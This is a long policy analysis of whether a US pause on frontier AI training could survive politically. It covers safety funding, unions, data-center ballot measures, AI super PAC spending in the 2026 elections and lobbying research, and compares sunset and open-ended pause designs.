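Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Redwood Research, another technical group, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

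Very little of this money would defend a pause directly. Miotti and colleagues want $50 million a year for ControlAI's campaign, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. They put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with that budget and about 30% with $500 million a year. These are guesses in a fundraising appeal. They imply that each percentage point costs $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the next $450 million. If the guesses are even roughly right, the campaign is held back more by donors' unwillingness to fund it than by a lack of money in the safety movement.

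Some funders also have a financial reason to hesitate. Coefficient's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so it depends less on Tuna and Moskovitz than it used to. But Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, says it has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Coefficient is also preparing for a possible wave of new donations, some of which could come from Anthropic employees made rich by the company's planned stock-market listing.

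Suppose a donor holds $2 billion of shares in an AI company and gives 5% of their value, or $100 million, to safety groups every year. If a pause halves the share price, the annual donation falls to $50 million, just as the companies start lobbying for repeal. A donor who sold the shares beforehand could keep giving the full amount, so a movement that expects to win a pause should want its donors to diversify early.

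AI wealth also makes it easier to call the AI safety movement an elite lobby. Curi reports that allies of President Trump have attacked Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good. If Trumbull is right that diffuse groups win by seeming legitimate, such attacks could hurt safety advocates more than a lack of members. Miotti and colleagues similarly expect governments to ignore a demand for a ban if it comes only from "a specific, small faction".

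One response is to recruit allies who are obviously not rich technologists. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such a list makes the movement look broader, but we can't infer from it whether a teachers' union would spend its own money to keep a limit on training.

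### Unions, artists and rights holders

Unions can organise without a patron because they already have members, dues and staff, which they would keep even if the public lost interest in AI. *Resources and Agendas* (2021), a reassessment of Walker's work, restates his conclusion that a group's route into politics depends on whether it has an existing membership or access to patrons and other resources.

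Unions, however, mostly want control over how employers use AI. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of actors, and won rules on consent and pay. In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced an AI training academy for teachers, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither union needs a halt in frontier development to get what it wants from an employer, and a pause on training wouldn't stop a studio from using the models it already has.

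A union would have a stronger reason to defend a pause if its members thought the next models would replace them. That reason could last for years and wouldn't depend on fear of extinction. But construction unions gain from data-center projects, so a labor federation that includes them may prefer to stay out of a fight over computing power.

Artists, authors and publishers want AI developers to ask permission and pay for the work they use in training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A law requiring licenses would make training more expensive, but it wouldn't limit how powerful a model a company could build once it had paid. Licensing might turn rights holders against a pause, because a publisher that sells its archive to AI developers has a reason to want more training. An illustrator who is losing commissions may still want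 less.

### Security officials

National security officials have salaries, legal powers and access to secret information, so they don't face the free-rider problem. Their main concern is who can use dangerous capabilities, which is why they interrupted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI this year. Hashim and Irwin report that in October a body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned an assessment of AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

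Export controls and checks before release restrict access. The same officials may want American developers to keep improving models for defense and intelligence, especially if they think China is doing the same. They might support a pause on commercial development while asking for a military exemption. Their support for a full halt would be more believable if a treaty also stopped foreign militaries, or if they had seen evidence that nobody could control the next generation of models.

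### The data-center votes of November 2026

The best evidence that ordinary people will organise against part of the AI industry comes from local votes on data centers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have favoured them, such as proposals to rezone residential land. Of the approved measures, five were complete bans, twelve were partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. The rest included zoning rules, requirements for voter approval and two non-binding statements.

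These towns were not typical of the country, because Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 41 measures and a local question often reaches the ballot after opponents have already organised. But opposition extends beyond them. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reports that at least 11 states were considering a pause on new construction in the spring.

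Olson's calculation helps explain why neighbours organise when the general public doesn't. Suppose a homeowner expects a data center to take $20,000 off the value of their house, and campaigning gives them a one in a thousand chance of changing the town's decision. The expected gain is $20, which might be enough to get the homeowner to a meeting. The citizen in the earlier example could expect only a hundredth of a cent from defending a national pause. Neighbours can also find each other easily, and they notice when one of them doesn't take part.

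Their reasons have little to do with how capable AI might become. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution, and connects the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. Monterey Park in California had banned data centers earlier in the year with 88% of the vote. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the ban's stated aim was to protect air, drinking water and public health.

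These voters would have much less reason to defend a ban on training alone than a moratorium on data center construction, which would give them what they want. A cap on all AI computing might also satisfy them if it made new sites unprofitable. Under a training ban, companies could still build data centers to run existing models, and residents would get the same noise and electricity bills from those.

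Local success could also weaken data center opponents' interest in a national pause. Monterey Park's ban stays in force until the city's voters reverse it, so its residents have already solved their own problem. Developers can still build in another town, so the ban may do nothing to slow AI. A federal attempt to override local bans would probably bring the residents back into national politics. Such an attempt is a realistic possibility, since local opposition has already led President Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

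Miotti and colleagues think that vague dislike of AI is not enough to sustain a ban on superintelligence and is sometimes harmful, because it lets politicians settle for half-measures. A senator could satisfy voters angry about electricity bills by making data centers pay more for power, then vote to end the pause. But hostility to data centers could still help protect the pause in a repeal vote. A senator with thousands of angry constituents may not want to side with the AI industry, even if few of those constituents have ever thought about training runs. Safety groups would have to tell these constituents that repeal would lead to more data centers, and that would have to be true of the particular pause.

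### Lobbyists and money on each side

The industry has far more lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts every pairing of a federal lobbyist with a client on AI issues in 2025. The table also includes lobbying fees from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), safety groups' filings from congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* and *Encode AI Corporation*, and political money from the Campaign Legal Center and Curi.

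| | Industry | Safety groups and other non-corporate clients |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist-client pairings on AI, 2025 | 5,016 | 1,094, including those of unions and universities |
| Federal lobbying money | Almost $130 million in 2025, from all clients | About $450,000 from FLI and $90,000 from Encode, across all filings |
| Political money for the 2026 elections | More than $180 million given | $48 million spent |

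The two columns don't represent two opposing sides. Many of the corporate clients are businesses such as Walmart that mainly use AI and may not care much about a pause, and most of the lobbyists also work on other subjects. Anthropic's political money counts as industry money even though the company supports regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave some of that money to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that it not be spent on elections. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, partly on safety standards. That is more than three times what FLI and Encode had reported in all the filings in the table.

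The figures also leave out a lot. Federal law generally requires someone to register as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for that client. Tanglis and O'Grady searched filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so they missed companies that described their subject as "energy infrastructure". They also point out that data-center companies try to influence electricity rules through industry consultations, which lobbying records don't cover. Election records have gaps too. The super PAC network Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

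Safety groups' influence is partly invisible too, since public education and research don't count as lobbying. But tax law makes it hard for them to use their wealth to lobby Congress directly. A charity that chooses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget, while companies have no such limit. Donors can avoid the cap by funding a different kind of nonprofit, but they lose the tax deduction.

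The gap would probably widen under a pause. If the companies and their allies spent ten times what all clients spent on AI lobbying in 2025, it would cost them about $1.3 billion a year, less than 0.2% of what the five biggest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Safety groups could match such an increase only if their patrons gave them far more money and tied a smaller share of it to research.

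### Who would still be there after several years

Groups with endowments are the most likely to keep defending a pause when nothing dramatic is happening. FLI could pay people for years to read proposed amendments and explain them to Congress. Technical organisations might last as long, because a pause would give them time to work on the problem it was meant to solve. Their evidence could also help legislators judge whether a request to loosen the pause was justified, though some of their researchers might conclude that it was.

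Unions and security agencies would support a pause even longer, but a union might drop its support in exchange for a guarantee against layoffs, and an agency might do so in exchange for stricter control over who uses the models. Residents would keep fighting new data centers as long as companies kept proposing them, but would stop if a pause ended the building boom.

Volunteers and small donors depend most on a visible threat to motivate them. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future raising money. He feared that a rich and ruthless group would frighten politicians into silence. Donors like him might return if the industry openly campaigned for repeal. They would be much less likely to notice a request for a technical exemption, which might never come up in an advertisement or an election.

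## Public attention and what political money can do

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few of them choose candidates based on it. A pause could therefore be popular without helping the politicians who defend it. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 think AI is moving too fast and 80 think it is moving too slowly. If one in 50 of the first group and one in five of the second would switch candidates over the issue, a politician who defended a pause would gain about 13 votes and lose 16.

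The prediction that the public will stop defending a pause is about how much attention people pay to the issue. It could come true even if just as many people still wanted the pause to continue.

### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and falls.

1. The problem exists, often in a serious form, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
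2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise a solution that won't disrupt ordinary life.
3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another problem takes over the news.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies that date from the period of enthusiasm usually remain.

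A pause would probably become law while the public was alarmed about AI, and people would notice its costs later, when share prices fell or a foreign company released a better model. But Downs also thought that a problem which had once held the public's attention could regain it more easily than a new problem could attract it. Even if voters forgot about the pause, the law and an agency responsible for it would still exist.

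Downs's main example was the environment. In 1965, 17% of Americans told Gallup that cleaner air and water should be among the government's top three priorities, and by 1970, 53% did. Interest fell during the 1970s, as he had predicted, but rose again in the late 1980s, and the Environmental Protection Agency survived the years in between. Some of the decline may also have come from the air getting cleaner. The theory is hard to test because Downs did not say how long each stage should last, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits it.

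Downs expected the issue-attention cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI has powerful beneficiaries, as Downs described, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone, and the subject is interesting in itself. Downs thought pollution would hold attention longer than most problems because it was visible and threatened nearly everyone. AI might threaten as many people, but the danger is much harder to see.

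### Quiet politics

Companies may benefit when attention falls. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical issues that few voters follow. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Dutch managers, for example, kept strong defences even though successive governments wanted to weaken them.

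When few voters follow an issue, a politician gains no votes by mastering its details. Legislators and journalists defer to managers, who know the subject, and managers often sit on the committees that draft the rules. These advantages shrink when voters start to care. Executive pay attracted much more public anger than takeover law did, and managers had less control over what politicians did about it.

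This fits Mark Smith's finding that American business was no more successful on issues that united it, because voters followed them. But business can also win when the public is paying attention. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and about 59% of voters approved it. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that such companies gain political power from customers who like their services. An AI company could seek similar support from people who use its chatbot every day.

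Culpepper's cases also cover only a few countries and one kind of rule, and a quiet win for business may mean only that nobody strongly disagreed. Still, if he and Downs are both broadly right, AI companies would do better to wait for attention to fall than to demand repeal in the first year of a pause.

### What Americans think of AI and how much it matters to them

The table compares three 2026 polls that asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast: a January Fox News poll of registered voters and two surveys of adults, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

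| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | The use of AI in the United States | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | How AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September | How AI is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The similar percentages don't prove that opinion was stable. Another 16% in Pew's poll were not sure, and among people who chose an answer, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. The equivalent AP-NORC figure is about 65%, but some people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. YouGov (2026) describes a 9–11 May poll in which 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, higher than the overall figure in either the Pew or the AP-NORC poll. In YouGov's next poll on the subject, three weeks later, 71% of Democrats,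 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said the same.

Answers to the same question from the same pollster give better evidence of change. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults how much they felt they knew about AI, and the share who answered "a great deal" or "a good amount" went from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026. Although they felt no better informed, Americans used AI more and thought less of it over that period, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Fox News poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023.

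Polls that ask how important an issue is can exaggerate its salience. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said so about the environment and economic growth. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

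AI does much worse when people rank it against other issues. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). That was in the first half of the year, before the arguments over data centers and a slowdown reached their height. A voter might also rank AI low but rank jobs or electricity prices high because of AI.

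Campaigns acted as though public attention was rising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats and their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and it counts broadly, including advertisements that link Republicans to Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos. Most of the messages concerned the cost of living, data centers or political corruption. A few warned about AI's dangers, but a voter could agree with nearly all the messages without having a view on limits to AI training.

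### How much the AI groups spent in 2026

AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by election day, 3 November, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million was meant to help Democrats and $29 million to help Republicans. The biggest spenders were Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First.

Reported totals range from $50 million to more than $237 million, mainly because they count different things.

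- **Money spent by the two main networks.** Sledge counted $50.7 million in the primaries, and The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) adds $8.5 million in the general election by late October. The remaining $20 million or so in White's total came from other AI groups and from the last days of the campaign.
- **Money raised by super PACs.** Citation Needed, White's publication, put the amount raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs at $75.8 million in July. They had spent less than a third of it on races by then.
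- **Money raised by super PACs and their allies.** Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports. This includes nonprofits that can pay for lobbying and advertising without naming their donors.
- **Money raised by the whole field.** Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) gives the widest count, with more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent by 17 groups up to 12 June.

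Federal totals also leave out state contests. Leading the Future funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to a federal law overriding state AI rules.

Sledge found that the two AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending, about $3 million of $59 million, into contested general-election races by late October. White's higher figure of 72% for competitive races also counts primaries and spending by the much richer cryptocurrency groups. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general-election races by 26 October, when it still reported $34 million in hand.

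Observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Super PACs that want to influence Congress also have reason to prefer safe seats, since the candidates they back will almost certainly be in Congress to vote. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

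### The New York primary and the South Carolina Senate race

The most expensive contest for the AI groups was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill. Rogelberg reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and that groups favouring regulation spent $19 million for him, a total of $27 million. Stan attributes about $15 million of the support to Public First, so other groups apparently provided about $4 million. The Leading the Future and Public First networks would then have spent about $23 million between them, close to Sledge's count of $21.3 million.

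Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had defeated its main target, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

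Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Encode lobbies for AI regulation, and Bores also had $19 million of support, which would make almost any candidate better known.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan calls this the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on a primary runoff. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

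Public First had a mixed record as well. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to a Democrat. It also spent $960,000 helping a Republican win a primary in Alabama, but he then lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures.

### Why the results don't show what the money did

These defeats may reflect which party the money backed, rather than money losing its power when voters are paying attention. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose regardless of its policy goals. *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election money backed winners. The figure was 3% of $345 million for SLF PAC, the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans, and 100% of $282 million for WinSenate,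 a Democratic counterpart. The LCV Victory Fund, an environmental group, scored 97%. It mostly supported Democrats, while the AI group's biggest bet was on a Republican, which is a simpler explanation for their different results than environmental money winning elections and AI money losing them.

Groups also choose whom to support partly based on who is likely to win. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that candidates backed by Leading the Future won several Republican primaries in March. One of them, Jessica Steinmann in Texas, also had President Trump's endorsement. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Across all groups, the side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate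 races in PaidForPolitics' count, but donors may have backed the stronger candidate to begin with.

Sherrod Brown's two Senate races in Ohio show how little one election result can prove about the effect of money. Crypto groups spent about $40 million on the 2024 race, which Brown lost, and Fairshake took the credit. They spent $64 million on the 2026 race, and he won. The extra money surely didn't help him, but he had a different opponent and 2026 was a much better year for Democrats. He might have lost in 2024 even if crypto groups had spent nothing.

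In some races, money from the two AI camps may have cancelled out. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, and then a group with backing from union members and AI safety researchers spent $612,000 to defeat her in the general election. She lost, but that doesn't show whether either sum changed many votes.

This was not a clean test of money's influence on a prominent issue either. Voters in many places were angry about data centers, but AI itself still ranked low among national priorities. The super PACs often avoided the subject too. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".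 The success or failure of such advertisements is not evidence of voters' views on AI.

Researchers would need similar races in which spending differed for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances to estimate the effect of the money. The 2026 elections support the narrower conclusion that politicians could oppose the industry without ending their careers. Lasher won, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who sponsored an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House, won a primary for the state senate.

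### The same money two years into a pause

Two years into a pause, the companies might want only changes that no longer require persuading voters. For example, they might ask a congressional committee to approve a narrower definition of training, or ask the agency to interpret the existing definition more leniently. Few voters would have an opinion on either request, and Culpepper expects business to do best under those conditions.

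Money buys much more in that setting. If a full-time lobbyist costs $500,000 a year, the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would pay for eight lobbyists for two years. They would know the subject better than most legislators, and they could offer draft amendments, technical evidence and expert witnesses. ControlAI reached 18 members of Congress in five months with roughly one employee, so eight lobbyists could probably speak to everyone on the relevant committees many times.

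Campaign money could help them get a hearing. White reports that crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three Democratic incumbents in safe or likely seats, all of whom had voted for the industry's two main bills. At that price, supporting 13 members of a 25-member committee would cost $13 million, less than half of what the AI groups spent on the New York primary. The incumbents might have favoured the industry anyway, but the money could still help keep them in office and show colleagues that such votes are rewarded.

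The groups can also influence members without spending anything on them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. A committee member who remembered the $8 million campaign against Bores might decide not to fight over a technical amendment. The industry's unpopularity would give that member little protection, since a super PAC can attack a candidate over crime or taxes without mentioning AI.

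The losses of 2026 make such threats less frightening. Opponents can also make the money an issue, as they did with an advertisement attacking Buckhout for her AI super PAC backing. Congressional elections are held every two years, so members who voted for an exemption would soon face voters, and a rival could accuse them of doing a favour for Big Tech. But the rival would need to know about the vote and explain in thirty seconds why it mattered, which is much harder for a change to the definition of a training run than for a vote to allow a local data center.

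Groups that favour regulation would not automatically spend their money defending the pause. Public First could decide that an exemption with a testing requirement was an improvement, and then both main AI networks would support it.

A few allies in Congress could not repeal the pause by themselves. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the AI groups might only be trying to buy a few friends, because a few members can be enough to stop regulation. Under a pause, those members would have to help pass a new law, unless the companies only needed them to stop Congress from closing a loophole. Low public attention can also protect a law, because it gives politicians little reason to reopen it.

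## The advantage of existing policy and the choice between expiry and repeal

People defending an existing law have a status quo advantage over those who want to change it, because changing a law takes more agreement than keeping it. AI companies have this advantage now, since existing law lets them train any model they can afford. An open-ended pause would shift the advantage to the pause's supporters, but if the pause had an end date, the companies would regain it on that date.

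### Most lobbying campaigns change nothing

The best evidence of the size of this advantage comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They drew a random sample of the issues that lobbyists in Washington were working on between 1999 and 2002, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied well-publicised fights, which are not typical of lobbying. They selected organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the rates that Medicaid paid for social work in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

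Typically one side wanted a change and the other defended existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, while defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. But policy had changed on more of the issues after four years than after two, so some campaigns that looked like failures were only slow. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

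These figures are less reassuring for a pause than they first appear. If 40% of campaigns succeed within four years, a law under constant attack has about a 12% chance of losing each year and a 53% chance of lasting five years. The comparison is rough because the 98 issues included small adjustments as well as attempts to overturn whole laws.

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may undercount lawsuits and issues that only an agency handles, so it offers little evidence about companies asking regulators for a more lenient reading of a rule. About 40% of the advocates in the sample were government officials working openly for one side, so a pause with few paid lobbyists could still do well if committed officials backed it.

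### Whose power existing policy reflects

Money may have more power than its weak link to policy change suggests. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects past power, because it is the result of earlier fights. The side that won them may need to spend money only on keeping what it has. If a rich industry got its tax break twenty years ago and nobody has managed to remove it since, a study of recent changes will record no victory for the industry.

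For now, the advantage of existing policy favours AI companies, which don't have to win any votes to keep training. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the coming recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

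A pause would have only part of this advantage when it became law. It would have the procedural part immediately, since the companies would need both chambers and the president to repeal it, and they would have to compete with every other subject for Congress's time. But most old policies also suit people who were powerful enough to change them if they had wanted to. A pause that Congress passed in the weeks after an AI disaster would not have been tested in this way, and some of the richest companies in the world would want to remove it, so the average success rate of defenders in the study probably overstates its chances of surviving.

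### What happens to laws that barely pass

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policy choices last over a much longer period. He collected more than 800 state policies that, in referendums since 1900, passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5%, so any large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the result itself. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, avoids comparing popular laws with unpopular ones, which would be misleading because a popular law might have passed sooner or later anyway.

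Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Many of the proposals that narrowly failed passed within the next few decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. After a century, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff found similar results for left-wing and right-wing policies and across topics. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

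His explanation is that a proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and that interest returns to normal after the vote. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies generated their own support, although other researchers think that some laws create groups that defend them. On his account, a law can outlive its popularity because hardly anyone is trying to change it.

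This weakens the argument that a pause would erode because the public stops paying attention. When attention fades, a law loses defenders, but it usually loses challengers too. If a pause became law and everyone then lost interest, it would probably stay in force.

If 80% of policies are still in force after a century, they disappear at an average rate of about 0.2% a year. The lobbying study implies a rate of 12% a year, more than fifty times higher. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies chose their cases. Baumgartner and colleagues selected issues that somebody was paid to work on, while many of the referendum policies presumably had no professional opponent after a few years. A pause would resemble the issues in the lobbying study because AI companies would not lose interest.

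Freitas-Groff also found that passing a policy made less difference to whether it was in force later if the subject had received heavy news coverage before the election season or directly affected many people. Passage also seemed to matter less where lawmakers could adjust a policy up or down, as with taxes. Congress often rejected a proposal and later passed a weaker version of it. An AI pause fits this pattern because AI is in the news every day, more than a billion people use it, and lawmakers can change a compute limit by editing one number. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so a pause with its limit raised a hundredfold might still count as in force.

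The size of a policy's effects, however, made no difference to how long it lasted. He measured size with a five-point rating and official forecasts of each policy's cost to the state budget. A pause would not necessarily be fragile just because a lot was at stake. But few of those referendums can have cost a handful of companies hundreds of billions of dollars, so his data include almost nothing comparable to a pause.

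### How often Congress ends what it started

By contrast, Congress often ended or restructured the federal domestic programs it created between 1971 and 2003, although people often assume that such spending programs are permanent. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, traced every one of these programs and found that how often they ended depended heavily on the partisan makeup of Congress. A program was most at risk when the parties' shares of seats had changed a lot since the Congress that created it.

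Unlike a spending program, a pause would need only enough money each year to enforce it. It would also lack the recipients who help many programs survive because they notice when payments stop. But a change of party would probably be about as dangerous to a pause as to a spending program. If Democrats passed the Sanders-Casar bill on party lines, it would be most at risk when Republicans next held both chambers and the presidency. A weaker pause with real Republican support might last longer, which is one reason to take Casar's "skinny bill" seriously.

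### Expiry and repeal with invented odds

If the House, the Senate and the president were each equally likely to favour the pause or the industry, and they decided independently, all three would favour the pause one time in eight and all three would favour the industry one time in eight. The other six times they would disagree and no bill would pass, so a pause that needed renewal would expire and an open-ended one would stay in force. An open-ended pause would therefore survive seven times in eight and a fixed-term pause only one time in eight, even if the politicians held the same opinions in both cases.

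Real politicians vote with their parties, so the three agree more often than that. But the president's party has lacked control of at least one chamber in most years since 1969, and will lack it again from January 2027.

Less extreme odds still produce a large gap over several years. The table compares a pause that Congress must renew every year, with an 85% chance of renewal each time, to an open-ended pause that has a 5% chance of repeal each year. The middle row shows a pause with a five-year term, which has the same yearly chance of repeal and an 85% chance of renewal at the end of each term.

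| Design | In force after five years | In force after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed every year | 44% | 20% |
| Renewed every five years | 66% | 43% |
| Open-ended | 77% | 60% |

The yearly pause would need a 95% chance of renewal each year to be as durable as the open-ended one, because the companies could end it by blocking renewal once.

The calculation treats each year's renewal as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because a Congress that has renewed a pause once is likely to do it again. If politics were equally likely to be friendly, with a 99% chance of renewal each year, or hostile, with a 71% chance, the chance of the first renewal would still be 85%, but the chance of surviving five renewals would rise from 44% to 57%. Renewal can become routine, as it has for the annual defense bill, but this is less likely when a rich industry opposes it every time.

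### The case for a sunset clause

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, may still be worth accepting if the pause could not pass without one. Hesitant legislators can vote for a two-year pause without committing to a permanent one. Using the odds in the table, an open-ended pause is about 1.74 times as likely as one renewed yearly to be in force after five years. But if requiring yearly renewal raised the odds of passing the law from 20% to 40%, the yearly version would be the better choice, because it would have an 18% chance of passing and still being in force five years later, compared with 15% for the open-ended version.

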